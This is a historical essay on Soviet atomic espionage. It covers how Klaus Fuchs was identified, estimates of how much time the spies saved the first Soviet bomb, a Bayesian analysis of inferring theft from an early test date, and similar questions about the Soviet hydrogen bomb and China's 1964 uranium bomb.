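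The weights Houghton reports total at most 1,380 pounds of uranium metal and compounds, or about 0.6 tons. The first Soviet production reactor alone needed about 150 tons of metal. Even if the shipments had been pure uranium, they would have supplied less than half of one percent of that, so the story was plausible only to someone who had not considered how much uranium a reactor holds.

### How investigators found Fuchs

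While the senators were asking where the help had come from, the FBI and British intelligence already had a suspect. They had found him through the Venona decrypts, which were unrelated to the Soviet test.

Soviet cipher clerks protected their wartime cables by turning each message into numbers and adding a string of random numbers from a pad. The system is unbreakable if a clerk uses every page of the pad only once. But in early 1942 the Soviet makers of the pads printed duplicates of thousands of pages, so some messages shared the same random numbers. If two plain messages *P*₁ and *P*₂ carry the same string *K*, subtracting one enciphered message from the other removes it:

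(*P*₁ + *K*) − (*P*₂ + *K*) = *P*₁ − *P*₂

The codebreakers then had to work out both messages from their difference and rebuild the Soviet codebook that had turned words into numbers. American Army codebreakers began the work in 1943 and recovered the texts in fragments over many years, so cables from 1944 were still yielding new suspects in 1949.

The AFSA memorandum of August 1950 lists as evidence against Fuchs the messages sent between 15 June and 14 November 1944 in which he appears under the cover name REST. According to the first message, REST had handed over part of a paper on separating uranium by diffusion. The FBI obtained the paper and found that Fuchs had written it while working in New York with the British mission. By August 1949 the FBI and British intelligence had identified him as REST.

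Fuchs was by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. MI5, the British security service, watched him through the autumn. It could not use the decrypts in court without revealing that the Americans were reading Soviet cables, so it needed a confession. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, first questioned Fuchs on 21 December 1949, and Fuchs denied spying. He confessed to Skardon on 24 January 1950, and police arrested him in London on 2 February. (Houghton dates the confession to February, when the case became public.) At his trial on 1 March, Fuchs pleaded guilty, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years.

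| Date | The bomb | The inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet test on 29 August | FBI and British intelligence identify Fuchs |
| September 1949 | Air Force detects debris on 3 September; Truman announces the explosion on 23 September | MI5 watches Fuchs |
| October 1949 | Joint Committee questions Hillenkoetter on 17 October | MI5 continues its inquiry |
| December 1949 | House committee hears the uranium charges | Skardon first questions Fuchs on 21 December |
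| January–March 1950 | | Confession on 24 January, arrest on 2 February, trial on 1 March |

The early test did not expose Fuchs, because investigators identified him before they knew about it. The AFSA memorandum gives only the month of his identification, but that month ended three days before the Air Force plane picked up the debris. The codebreakers would still have identified him from the cables if the Soviets had tested in 1953 as forecast, and without their work the early test would have given the FBI no name to pursue.

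The test may have influenced how hard MI5 pressed Fuchs, since a suspected spy at Harwell was more alarming once the Soviets had a bomb. But it added nothing to the evidence against him. The cable that first exposed him was about diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, while Joe-1, the bomb the Soviets tested, used plutonium.

### The other spies

The public learned about the other spies in an order that depended on who confessed, not on how much each had given away. The chain of confessions ran from Fuchs through Harry Gold to David Greenglass, whom the codebreakers had also traced in messages from 1944. It stopped at Julius Rosenberg, who refused to talk. AFSA noted that Rosenberg's silence left the FBI without a satisfactory basis for arresting or questioning another suspect, whom it believed to be an atomic scientist.

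A Soviet cable of 12 November 1944 gave the name of Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, without a cover name. According to the cable, he had handed over a report on the laboratory, with the names of its leading people and their projects, on the advice of his friend Saville Sax. In August 1950 both men were at the University of Chicago. AFSA explained that the FBI could not yet arrest them because it had no sign of their spying outside the decrypted messages. The government never charged either of them, and the public learned of Hall's role only in the mid-1990s, when the National Security Agency released the Venona decrypts.

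Two others remained unknown to the public for longer. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, had worked at atomic plants in Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio. He became widely known in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin posthumously gave him Russia's highest honour. In 2019, the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified the other, Oscar Seborer, who had been an engineer at Los Alamos.

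AFSA was too confident when it wrote in August 1950 that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring. Americans who thought Fuchs and the Rosenbergs were the only spies had an incomplete list, and so did anyone who used that list to estimate how much the Soviets had gained.

### What people made of the confession

Fuchs's confession made espionage the only one of the six explanations that someone had admitted to. He had also worked on implosion in Hans Bethe's division at Los Alamos, so he had access to information about the kind of bomb the debris had revealed. Houghton writes that newspapers then ran stories about atomic spying almost daily until the Rosenbergs were executed in 1953, which made it easy to believe that Russia had stolen the bomb rather than developed it. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover encouraged this belief, writing in *Reader's Digest* that spies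 had stolen "the basic secrets of nuclear fission", although scientists had published the discovery of fission in 1939.

Hoover had good evidence that spies had passed secrets to Moscow. He was much less qualified to judge how much the secrets had helped the Soviet project, because that required knowledge of Soviet reactors, factories and laboratories. The Venona cables could show what an agent had delivered, but not whether Soviet engineers had needed it or when they would have worked it out themselves.

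The CIA's atomic analysts went to the opposite extreme. Steury found that on 10 July 1950, more than four months after Fuchs's trial, they still did not believe the Soviets had gained any benefit from penetrating the Manhattan Project. He paraphrases their view in a note, citing the first page of estimate CIA/SCI-2/50. The analysts must have known about the theft, since Fuchs's conviction had been widely reported.

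Before the test, analysts could dismiss espionage because they believed a shortage of good ore would set the pace of the Soviet program. Joe-1 refuted that argument, so an analyst who still wanted to dismiss espionage in July 1950 needed a different reason.

The view is especially striking because the CIA's analysts could have told Congress that their forecast had been sound and that spies had upset it. Instead they denied that the spies had made any difference, which made the error entirely their own.

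The FBI and the CIA's estimators exchanged some papers. In January 1951 the CIA sent the FBI a copy of its next *Semi-Annual Estimate of the Status of the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1951), under rules that allowed each office one copy. By then ORE no longer existed, Hillenkoetter had left, and the Joint Committee's staff were working on the study that would credit the spies with saving the Soviet program at least 18 months.

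## How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet project range from six months to more than three years, and the congressional figure is 18 months. The estimators counted different spies, and some looked at the whole Soviet programme and others at only the first test. A spy could spare Soviet scientists years of work without bringing the test forward if something else was delaying the bomb.

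### What the spies passed on

Fuchs passed on the most. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he had access to everything at Los Alamos and everything about gaseous diffusion, the only method of enriching uranium that Oak Ridge still used in 1951. He sent Moscow extensive written data on both. He also reported on British work at Harwell and knew the American plans for improved bombs and the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

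In September 1945, Fuchs told his courier Harry Gold how fast the United States was producing enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a page on the Atomic Archive website. Such figures had political value, though they could not help anyone build a bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about the historian David Holloway's book of the same name, credits Fuchs with letting Moscow know how few bombs the Americans had: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948.

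Theodore Hall, a young physicist whom the American government never charged, gave Moscow a second description of the plutonium bomb and some information on enriching uranium. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plans of the Oak Ridge works. The Joint Committee attributed the 18 months saved to four other men.

Allan Nunn May wrote a general report on atomic energy and handed over tiny samples of uranium. He said that most of his information was of a kind that would soon be published. The Joint Committee did not believe him, because he had access to far more than the public knew even in 1951, and thought it prudent to assume that he had told the Soviets nearly everything important. This was sensible for a security review, but it went beyond what anyone knew about the help the Soviets had received.

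The committee made a similar assumption about Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on a Canadian reactor and fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. It had no proof that he had spied before then. If he had not, his knowledge could not have affected the 1949 test, which took place a year before he fled.

David Greenglass, the machinist, described a non-nuclear part of the weapon and drew a sketch of the bomb. The committee ranked him last of the four. After Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, his Soviet superior sent him back to Fuchs but told him another visit to Greenglass was not worthwhile. The committee published this assessment in April 1951, the same month Judge Kaufman blamed the Rosenbergs for the bomb's early arrival. As far as the committee knew, all the atomic information the Rosenbergs had passed on came through Greenglass.

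| Person | Subject of the information | Work it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Weapon design, uranium enrichment, American output and plans | Weapons laboratory; enrichment plants |
| Hall | Weapon design, uranium enrichment | Weapons laboratory; enrichment plants |
| McNutt | Plans of the Oak Ridge works | Enrichment plants |
| May | General report and samples; possibly reactors | Reactors, if he told what he knew |
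| Greenglass | A non-nuclear part of the weapon | Weapons laboratory |
| Pontecorvo | Reactors, but without proof that he passed on anything before 1950 | Reactors |

Most of the well-documented information concerned weapon design and enriched uranium, but the plutonium for Joe-1 had to be made in reactors. The committee noticed this and suggested that Pontecorvo might have supplied the missing reactor information. At least some of it came from other people. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the Soviet office that handled the stolen papers after the war, recalled that its safes held about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports, including descriptions of several kinds of reactor.

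### How Kurchatov used the material

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised his work, that the stolen papers gave his team important guidelines and allowed it "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly. Kurchatov also learned from the papers about methods that his own scientists had not considered. In September 1944 he told Beria that he had been studying some 3,000 pages of new material.

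The papers helped Kurchatov choose among routes to a bomb. A government that starts from nothing has to decide whether to make plutonium or enrich uranium, and by which process. The Americans had pursued several options at once because they could not tell which would work, and Kurchatov could see which ones they had kept. The papers also showed him dead ends to avoid. Fuchs later said that his information had done this.

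Kurchatov also used the papers to check Soviet results. He could not tell most of his colleagues that the papers existed, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and left the physicists to do the work. In a story that circulated among Soviet physicists, he would take a new calculation to his safe, compare it with the American figure and send its author away to try again. The story may be exaggerated, but it fits his need to get correct answers without revealing his source.

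Soviet leaders did not trust their spies, and Beria suspected that the West was planting false reports to make the Soviet Union waste money. Physicists therefore repeated much of the work, which reduced the time that the stolen results saved. Verifying a result is still usually quicker than discovering it, because the physicist knows what answer to expect. Fuchs and Hall both supplied descriptions of the bomb, which made a deception less likely.

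After Hiroshima the Soviet government organised its atomic intelligence work more formally. Vladimir Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study for the US Air Force Academy based on Russian publications, describes the decree of 20 August 1945 that set up the Special Committee. Under one paragraph of the decree, Beria was to obtain fuller technical and economic information about foreign uranium industries and atomic bombs. On 28 September the committee created Bureau No. 2, headed by the secret police general Pavel Sudoplatov, to translate and process the incoming intelligence.

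### What the estimators counted

Gordon Dean made the earliest public estimate, one to two years, in November 1950. According to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, he told an American magazine that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This explains why Dean took the case so seriously, but to calculate the time saved, he would also have needed to know how far Soviet designers had got on their own, and American intelligence could not tell him.

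The Joint Committee argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. It then credited the Soviet programme with the same gain.

This comparison is a weak guide to the date of Joe-1 for two reasons. First, the Americans had the money and industry to act on such knowledge immediately, whereas the Soviets still lacked uranium and plants. Second, the committee was assessing the whole programme as of 1951, including enriched uranium and the ability to attack the West with a stockpile of bombs. Knowing which of the three American methods of enriching uranium worked best would have saved the Soviets a great deal of money and labour, but it could have sped up plutonium production only by freeing people and equipment for the reactors.

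Holloway worked from Soviet archives and interviews with participants. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he found that by the best estimates the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Measured from the August 1949 test, that is a saving of 16 to 40 months, and the upper end is well beyond Dean's two years. Holloway also argued that Soviet physicists could make good use of the stolen papers only because their own research was so advanced, which means the time saved depended on the scientists as well as the spies.

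The scientists had a reason to play down the spies' contribution. After the Cold War, Soviet intelligence veterans claimed that espionage had produced the bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents the bomb designers' reply. Yuli Khariton, who had led the weapons laboratory, and the physicist Yuri Smirnov rejected the claim and pointed to Soviet nuclear research before 1941. In *The Khariton version*, they also accused some members of the secret service of exaggerating their role. The prewar research is good evidence that Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb, but does not show how long they would have taken.

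Arkady Brisch, who worked on the first bomb, said in an interview that the project had gained "only a year at the most" from Fuchs, and he attributed this view to many competent scientists. But those scientists may not have known what they owed to the spies. Kurchatov had hidden the source of his suggestions, and an engineer who received a good idea in a meeting could easily have remembered it as Soviet work. In *Nucleair evenwicht*, a Dutch thesis on spying and science in the Soviet project, Botermans (2024) reports Khariton's remark that secrecy had left most participants with separate pieces of a mosaic.

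Andrei Sakharov, who joined the weapons programme in 1948 and later became a dissident, disagreed with Khariton. According to Botermans, he thought the bomb would have come much later without American information, or perhaps not at all. It is hard to believe that a country with such capable physicists and a ruler so determined to have the bomb would never have built one. But Sakharov had less reason than the senior designers to defend their reputation, and his view is a warning against treating a year as the settled opinion of those who were there.

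Estimates in later summaries fall in the middle of the range. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) puts the saving at six months to two years. The Federation of American Scientists cites "some estimates" that Fuchs, May and perhaps ten unidentified scientists together saved about two years.

| Estimate | Time saved | Whose spying | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
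| Dean, November 1950 | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs | Fuchs's knowledge of the bomb |
| Joint Committee, April 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | What the same knowledge would have saved the Americans |
| Sakharov, 1990 | Much longer, perhaps decisive | All | Memories of the weapons programme |
| Holloway, in Carnegie Quarterly | 16 to 40 months | All intelligence on the American bomb | Archives, interviews and earlier estimates |
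| Brisch, undated | A year at most | Fuchs | Opinion of Soviet scientists |
| National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014 | 6 months to 2 years | All | Survey of scholarship |
| Federation of American Scientists, undated | About 2 years | Fuchs, May and about ten others | Unnamed estimates |

Several of these figures overlap between one and two years, but the overlap provides less support than it seems to, because the later summaries rely on earlier opinions rather than new measurements. None of the figures comes with a published schedule showing which task would have finished late without the stolen papers.

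### What the test was waiting for

The Soviets could not test a bomb until they had both a working design and enough plutonium for it, so whichever came later set the earliest possible test date.

*The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that Soviet intelligence sent Beria a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945. Soviet engineers still had to make every part with their own materials and prove that it worked. Brisch says that his group began its experiments early in 1948, and that disappointing results that year forced it to do more.

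The Soviets were also slow to produce plutonium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that they had difficulty producing it after F-1, their first research reactor, started up, and that the production reactor worked satisfactorily only in the autumn of 1948. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the production reactor reached its design power in June of that year. Both dates can be right, since a reactor can reach full power and then need months of repairs and adjustment.

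| Date | Weapon | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Beria receives the American plan | Kurchatov has already chosen a design for the production reactor |
| December 1946 | | F-1 starts |
| Early 1948 | Brisch's group begins experiments | |
| June 1948 | | Production reactor reaches design power |
| Autumn 1948 | | Production reactor works satisfactorily |
| December 1948 to February 1949 | | Separation and metallurgical plants open |
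| Mid-1949 | Date of the finished design uncertain | Enough plutonium for one bomb |
| August 1949 | Factory makes the bomb's components | Soviets test Joe-1 |

The Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a test until mid-1949, more than three and a half years after Beria received the plan. Even if they had built a perfect weapon the day the plan arrived, they could not have tested it sooner. The stolen design therefore brought the test forward only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready.

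A short formula expresses this. Let *d* be the number of months that the stolen plan saved the weapons laboratory, and let *s* be the slack, the number of months by which the finished design was ready before the plutonium. If everything else had stayed the same, losing the plan would have delayed the test by

delay = *d* − *s*, or zero if *s* is larger than *d*

Suppose the stolen plan saved the designers two years. The theft then brought the test forward by two years if they finished at the same time as the plutonium plant, or by 18 months if they finished six months before it. If the plan had saved only six months and they had still finished six months before the plant, the theft would not have changed the date.

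The sources do not show when the design was finished, so the time between the design and the plutonium is unknown. The American project gives a rough idea of how long Soviet designers might have needed without espionage. Los Alamos discovered in 1944 that the simpler type of bomb would not work with plutonium, and it tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, so it solved the problem in 18 months at most. Soviet designers might have discovered the same problem early in 1947, once the F-1 reactor could provide plutonium for study. At the American pace, they would have had a design by mid-1948, a year before the plutonium was ready. At half that pace, they would have finished at the start of 1950, about six months after the plutonium was ready, and at a third of the pace, in mid-1951, about two years after.

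These three cases range from no delay to a two-year delay, which covers most published estimates. For espionage to have saved two years on weapon design, Soviet designers without it would have had to work at about a third of the speed of Los Alamos. That is possible, since Los Alamos had an extraordinary concentration of talent and had begun studying implosion before it needed it. But Soviet physicists might have foreseen the problem before they had plutonium to measure.

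The Soviets' own design provides a second check. Brisch says that they had one but built the first bomb to the American design to save time, and that they tested their own in 1951. If that was their second test, in September, it came about 25 months after Joe-1. Without the American plan, the Soviets might have tested their first bomb that much later. They might also have finished their own design sooner than they did, because the work became less urgent after Joe-1. But by then the designers had studied the American plan and seen a copy of it explode, so their progress does not show how long they would have taken without either.

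Stalin wanted the surest route to a bomb as well as the fastest, which was another reason to copy. The project's leaders had good reason to fear for their lives if the first test failed, and a failure would also have used up all their plutonium. By the end of 1950 the Soviets had five more bombs of the same type, or about one every three months after the test. Replacing the plutonium from a failed test would therefore have taken about three months, not counting the time needed to find the fault. A proven design made such a delay less likely, whether or not it brought the planned test date forward.

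Information about reactors could save time more directly. The test could not take place until there was enough plutonium, so saving a month on the production reactor or the separation plant could bring it a month closer. Stolen information may have helped Kurchatov build F-1, which helped his team prepare the production reactor. But the time this information could save was limited, because a reactor cannot start without enough uranium, which was scarce in 1946 and 1947.

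Fuchs's detailed knowledge of gaseous diffusion could help least with Joe-1. It was valuable for later weapons and for increasing the size of the stockpile, so it explains little about the August 1949 test, though it deserved a large place in the Joint Committee's assessment.

### What the Soviets could learn without spies

Soviet builders learned a great deal from the Smyth Report, which the American government released to the public on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. It described the organisation and scale of the wartime project, the processes that had worked and much of the physics, but left out the design of the bomb. Gordin writes that the Soviets used it as a guide to enriching uranium, a list of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers whom their government drafted into the project.

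General Groves approved this publication although he was known for being strict about secrecy. He and his colleagues thought the public had a right to know something about the bomb, and that the Soviets could easily discover most of what the publication contained anyway. A single official account would also tell former employees what they could discuss. Groves thought the valuable secrets were the technical details. His critics replied that a general outline could save a rival a great deal of time, and Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong.

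The spies can take only limited credit for the outline, because Stalin's government began its full programme on 20 August 1945, nine days after the report came out. A spy who revealed in 1944 that the Americans were making plutonium in reactors gave Kurchatov's small laboratory a head start in planning, but the many engineers who joined later could soon read the same information in the published report. The spies helped those engineers mainly by supplying what the report omitted, above all the design of the plutonium bomb.

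The other major lesson was that an atomic bomb worked, which the Americans demonstrated publicly. Soviet spies had reported on the British project since 1941. Stalin dismissed the first reports as disinformation, according to Shamberg, and did not found an atomic laboratory until February 1943. In April 1944 it had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Even after Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945, Soviet leaders felt little urgency.

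After Truman told Stalin about a new weapon at Potsdam in July 1945, Stalin ordered his advisers to hurry Kurchatov along, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. After Hiroshima, he told Kurchatov to ask for anything he liked. Carnegie Quarterly cites a 1950 CIA estimate that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. That number may be far too high, but the project had plainly outgrown a laboratory of 74 people.

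Four years of secret reports had not persuaded Stalin to fund more than a small laboratory. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led him to start a national programme. Nobody can say how long he would have waited without Hiroshima, so there is no reliable estimate of how much time the bombing saved the Soviet programme, but it could be more than Fuchs saved. The spies' reports did help Kurchatov to have a team and a plan ready when the money arrived.

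It is harder to say how much the founding of that small laboratory owed to spies. Intelligence from Britain contributed to it, but so did Soviet scientists. The physicist Georgy Flerov suspected that the Western allies had a secret programme and urged Stalin in 1942 to start research, according to *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an encyclopedia article. Without spies, Kurchatov might still have had a laboratory in 1943, or he might not have started until August 1945.

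According to Lowenhaupt, German physicists had also worked out most of reactor theory by the end of the war. Some of the help Kurchatov received on reactors could therefore have come from captured scientists rather than stolen papers. An estimate of the time espionage saved should assume that the Soviets still had this help, still had the Smyth Report and still knew about Hiroshima, and that they lacked only what the spies supplied.

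### The date without espionage

The counterfactual date is the date on which the Soviets would have tested their first bomb without espionage. To find it, add the time the spies saved to 29 August 1949. The test came 46 months before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date, so if the spies saved *S* months, the part of the surprise that they do not explain is

46 − *S* months

| Time saved by espionage | Counterfactual date | Time before mid-1953 | Share of the surprise left |
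|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | February 1950 | 40 months | 87 percent |
| 12 months | August 1950 | 34 months | 74 percent |
| 18 months | February 1951 | 28 months | 61 percent |
| 24 months | August 1951 | 22 months | 48 percent |
| 40 months | December 1952 | 6 months | 13 percent |

If the spies saved one to two years, about half to three quarters of the surprise would have remained without them. Most published estimates of the time saved are two years or less. In the last row, which uses the end of 1952, the latest date consistent with Holloway's estimate, espionage explains nearly the whole gap. If Sakharov's opinion is right, espionage could explain all of it. The claim that most of the surprise came from a bad forecast therefore depends on rejecting the longest estimates, and the critical path gives some reason to do so. With a delay of 40 months, the plutonium would have been ready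 more than three years before the bomb, unless the reactors had also taken longer without the stolen information.

The calculation treats each estimate as time saved on the first test, although the Joint Committee was describing the whole programme and Dean was describing Fuchs alone. Adding the time saved by Hall and the others to Dean's figure would count some of it twice, because Hall's description of the bomb contained much of the same information as Fuchs's. Losing one of the two men would therefore have delayed the Soviets much less than losing both.

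The sum also assumes that Stalin would have run the project the same way without spies. He might have reacted to slow progress on the weapon by giving the laboratory more people and equipment, which would have shortened the delay. Or his scientists might have taken resources away from the reactors to pursue several designs at once, as the Americans had pursued several ways of enriching uranium.

Espionage explains much more of the gap if Joe-1 is compared with the CIA's earliest date, mid-1950. The test came 10 months before that, so a saving of 12 months would account for the entire difference. Without the spies, the Soviets would then have tested in August 1950, within the range the CIA had given the president. A saving of 18 months would move the test to February 1951, close to the British forecast of January 1951. If the spies saved less than 10 months, the bomb would have arrived before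 the CIA thought possible even without them.

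## How strongly an early result points to theft

An early test is good evidence of theft only if the same test would have been unlikely without theft. Using Bayes' rule to weigh the two possibilities requires an estimate of the chance that the Soviets would have tested so early on their own. Nobody in Washington had a good way of estimating that chance in 1949.

### Three claims about theft

People who said that the Soviets had stolen the bomb often merged three claims:

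- Spying occurred, because agents tried to obtain secrets.
- It succeeded, because useful secrets reached the people building the bomb.
- It caused the early result, because without those secrets the test would have come late enough to surprise nobody.

The claims that spying occurred, that it succeeded, and that it caused the early result need different evidence. Each claim requires the one before it, so the third can never be more probable than the first. A confession can prove that spying occurred. An investigator needs records from the receiving side, such as Kurchatov's letters about the stolen papers, to show that it succeeded. A historian needs the project's schedule to show that it caused the early result, and has to work out which task would have finished late without the stolen information.

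An early date supports the first two claims only if spying could have saved time, because spying that saves no time doesn't change the chance of an early test. Both claims are true for Joe-1, but by most estimates spying accounts for half of the surprise or less.

### Bayes' rule and the input estimate

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30 percent chance means odds of 3 to 7. In this form, Bayes' rule is

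odds of theft after the evidence = odds of theft before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an early test if theft occurred, divided by the chance of an early test if it did not.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not represent anyone's beliefs in 1949. Let "theft" mean that useful secrets reached the builders. Suppose the chance of theft before the test is 30 percent, and a country with stolen secrets has a 50 percent chance of testing early.

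Analysts who trust their estimate of the rival's resources might put the chance of an early test without theft at only 2 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 50 divided by 2, or 25. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/7 by 25 gives odds of about 10.7 to 1, which is a 91 percent chance of theft. Analysts who admit how poor their inputs are might put the chance of an early test without theft at 25 percent. The ratio falls to 2, and the chance of theft is 46 percent. Both groups saw the same test and started with the same suspicion, so their conclusions differ only because of how far they trust their resource estimates.

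Even modest doubt about the inputs makes a large difference. Let *q* be the analysts' confidence that their inputs are right. Suppose that an early test without theft has a 2 percent chance if they are right and a 50 percent chance if they are wrong. The overall chance of an early test without theft is

*q* × 2 percent + (1 − *q*) × 50 percent

If *q* is 90 percent, the chance of an early test without stolen secrets is 6.8 percent, more than three times the original 2 percent, and the likelihood ratio drops from 25 to about 7. Wrong inputs would also make an early test more likely for a country with stolen secrets, but that chance is already 50 percent, so it can at most double.

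The chance that theft caused the early result is lower still, because some countries that tested early with stolen secrets would have done so without them. If stolen secrets never slow a project down, and countries with and without them are otherwise alike, this fraction is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, or half when the ratio is 2.

| Confidence in the inputs | Chance of an early test without theft | Likelihood ratio | Chance of theft | Chance that theft made the test early |
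|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2 percent | 25 | 91 percent | 88 percent |
| 90 percent | 6.8 percent | 7.4 | 76 percent | 66 percent |
| About 50 percent | 25 percent | 2 | 46 percent | 23 percent |
| None | 50 percent | 1 | 30 percent | 0 percent |

American analysts in 1949 had little reason to be 90 percent confident, because Soviet secrecy made it hard for outsiders to know how much plutonium the Soviets planned to make. Bukharin describes how Kurchatov urged Beria to move the plutonium works to a lake in the Urals, because steam from cooling towers would have given away the original site. He also quotes Mikhail Gladyshev, who recalled that even when he was the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew how much plutonium it was supposed to make.

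The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A senator who remembered Alan Nunn May's conviction for atomic spying might have put the chance of theft at 80 percent before Joe-1. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the early test would raise his figure to 89 percent, an increase of only 9 points.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

On 12 August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from nuclear fusion. According to the Wilson Center, the timing shocked the United States again. The Soviets even seemed to be ahead in portability. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes their device as a bomb that an aircraft could carry, with about 20 times the power of the one dropped on Nagasaki, while the American device weighed some 80 tons.

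A theory of theft already existed. In April 1952 the physicist Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, briefed Secretary of State Dean Acheson on its history. According to *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019), Teller pointed out that Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the weapon at Los Alamos, and argued that the United States should assume the Soviets knew nearly as much about building one as the Americans did.

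Hans Bethe replied the following month in a secret history, much of which Hirsch and Mathews obtained through a freedom of information request (*The H-Bomb*, 1990). Bethe wrote that calculations in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong, so a Soviet project that relied on Fuchs would have failed too. He said the Americans had found a workable design in 1951 only through "a series of accidents", and he thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course.

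Bethe meant this as reassurance, but it implied that the Soviets were very unlikely to succeed independently. Anyone who agreed would have strong grounds for suspecting theft if the Soviets did arrive at the same design.

The 1953 explosion did not test this. A panel that included Bethe and Enrico Fermi analysed the debris in September and concluded that the Soviet bomb did not use the American design. This was useful evidence against copying, which the debris from Joe-1 could not provide. But on 22 November 1955 the Soviets tested a bomb that worked on the same principle as the American one.

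Writers have proposed several ways the secret could have leaked. Hirsch and Mathews thought the Soviets might have discovered the principle by analysing fallout from the American test of November 1952. They asked Bethe whether the Soviets would have needed about three years to use such a clue, and he answered, "You are exactly right." This too was an inference from timing. They had firmer support from Britain, where scientists had learned the principle from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, but that shows only that the method could work.

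Two former American weapons scientists, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, later blamed an unidentified spy at Los Alamos for giving the Soviets the H-bomb. Reed's interest grew after he met Russian bomb designers in 1997, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009). One of them, Lev Feoktistov, had suggested that espionage unrelated to Fuchs played a part. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating.

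The historian David Holloway compared the explanations in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette (2009). He rejected the fallout explanation, found no real evidence for a new spy and thought Fuchs's material might have provided some inspiration. He found the explanation that the Soviets had worked independently persuasive.

Soviet documents support Holloway's view. Wellerstein and Geist report that Fuchs gave Moscow extremely detailed accounts of American work up to 1946. But the information was of limited value, and the Soviets had their own research programme on the same design, which the Americans had failed to make work. Wellerstein and Geist think the successful Soviet design probably grew out of the 1953 bomb, a route the Americans had not taken. Even after developing it, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle, which they would have known if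 they had copied the American design.

The Soviet record has gaps, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped invent the design, reportedly said he thought it was independent but was not sure where it came from. Still, the evidence for theft is much weaker than Bethe's "remarkable coincidence" suggests. Bethe considered how likely another country was to repeat the accidents that led the Americans to their design, when he should have considered how likely it was to reach the same principle by any route.

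Comparing dates would also have misled an investigator. The Americans tested their first hydrogen bomb seven years and three months after their first atomic bomb. At that pace, the Soviets would have tested theirs in December 1956, so the 1955 test came about 13 months early. But the Americans had made little progress on the weapon before 1949, so their interval was a poor measure of how long the work had to take.

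Another pair of dates looks even more suspicious but is not enough to establish theft. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost six secret pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The first known Soviet record of the successful design dates from January 1954. The FBI found no evidence that a foreign agent had taken the pages and thought they had most likely been thrown out with the rubbish. Wellerstein adds that a spy would have had little reason to take only one of the two secret documents in Wheeler's envelope.

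The loss had serious consequences even without proof of theft. William Borden, the congressional official who had arranged for Wheeler to see the pages, lost his job. In November 1953 he wrote to the FBI that Robert Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. He had no new evidence, but his letter led to the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Nothing in Wellerstein's account suggests that Borden reasoned from the August test.

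### China's uranium bomb

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, somewhat earlier than the United States expected. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reproduces an American estimate dated 26 August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, although satellite photographs showed that the test site was almost ready.

The material in the bomb surprised American analysts much more. They had expected plutonium, partly because earlier nuclear powers had used it in their first tests. In 1963 they had seen what they took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou in aerial photographs, and they built their forecast around it. The debris showed that China had used highly enriched uranium.

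China had produced something that its known factories supposedly could not make. This was a mismatch of quality, like the one behind Senator Johnson's question about how the Soviets had found "the best way". On 2 November, Thomas Hughes, the head of intelligence at the State Department, reviewed the possible explanations in *The Chinese Test*. They included a secret gift from abroad, but not theft.

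Hughes began with a plant at Lanzhou that his colleagues already knew about. A 1959 photograph had shown a large uranium enrichment building there, "unmistakably of Soviet design", without the electric power to run it. Analysts who studied new photographs in September 1963 thought the building was complete but idle. Most experts believed that one such building could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. After the test, they worked out several ways it might have done so, but Hughes called all of them "only just feasible".

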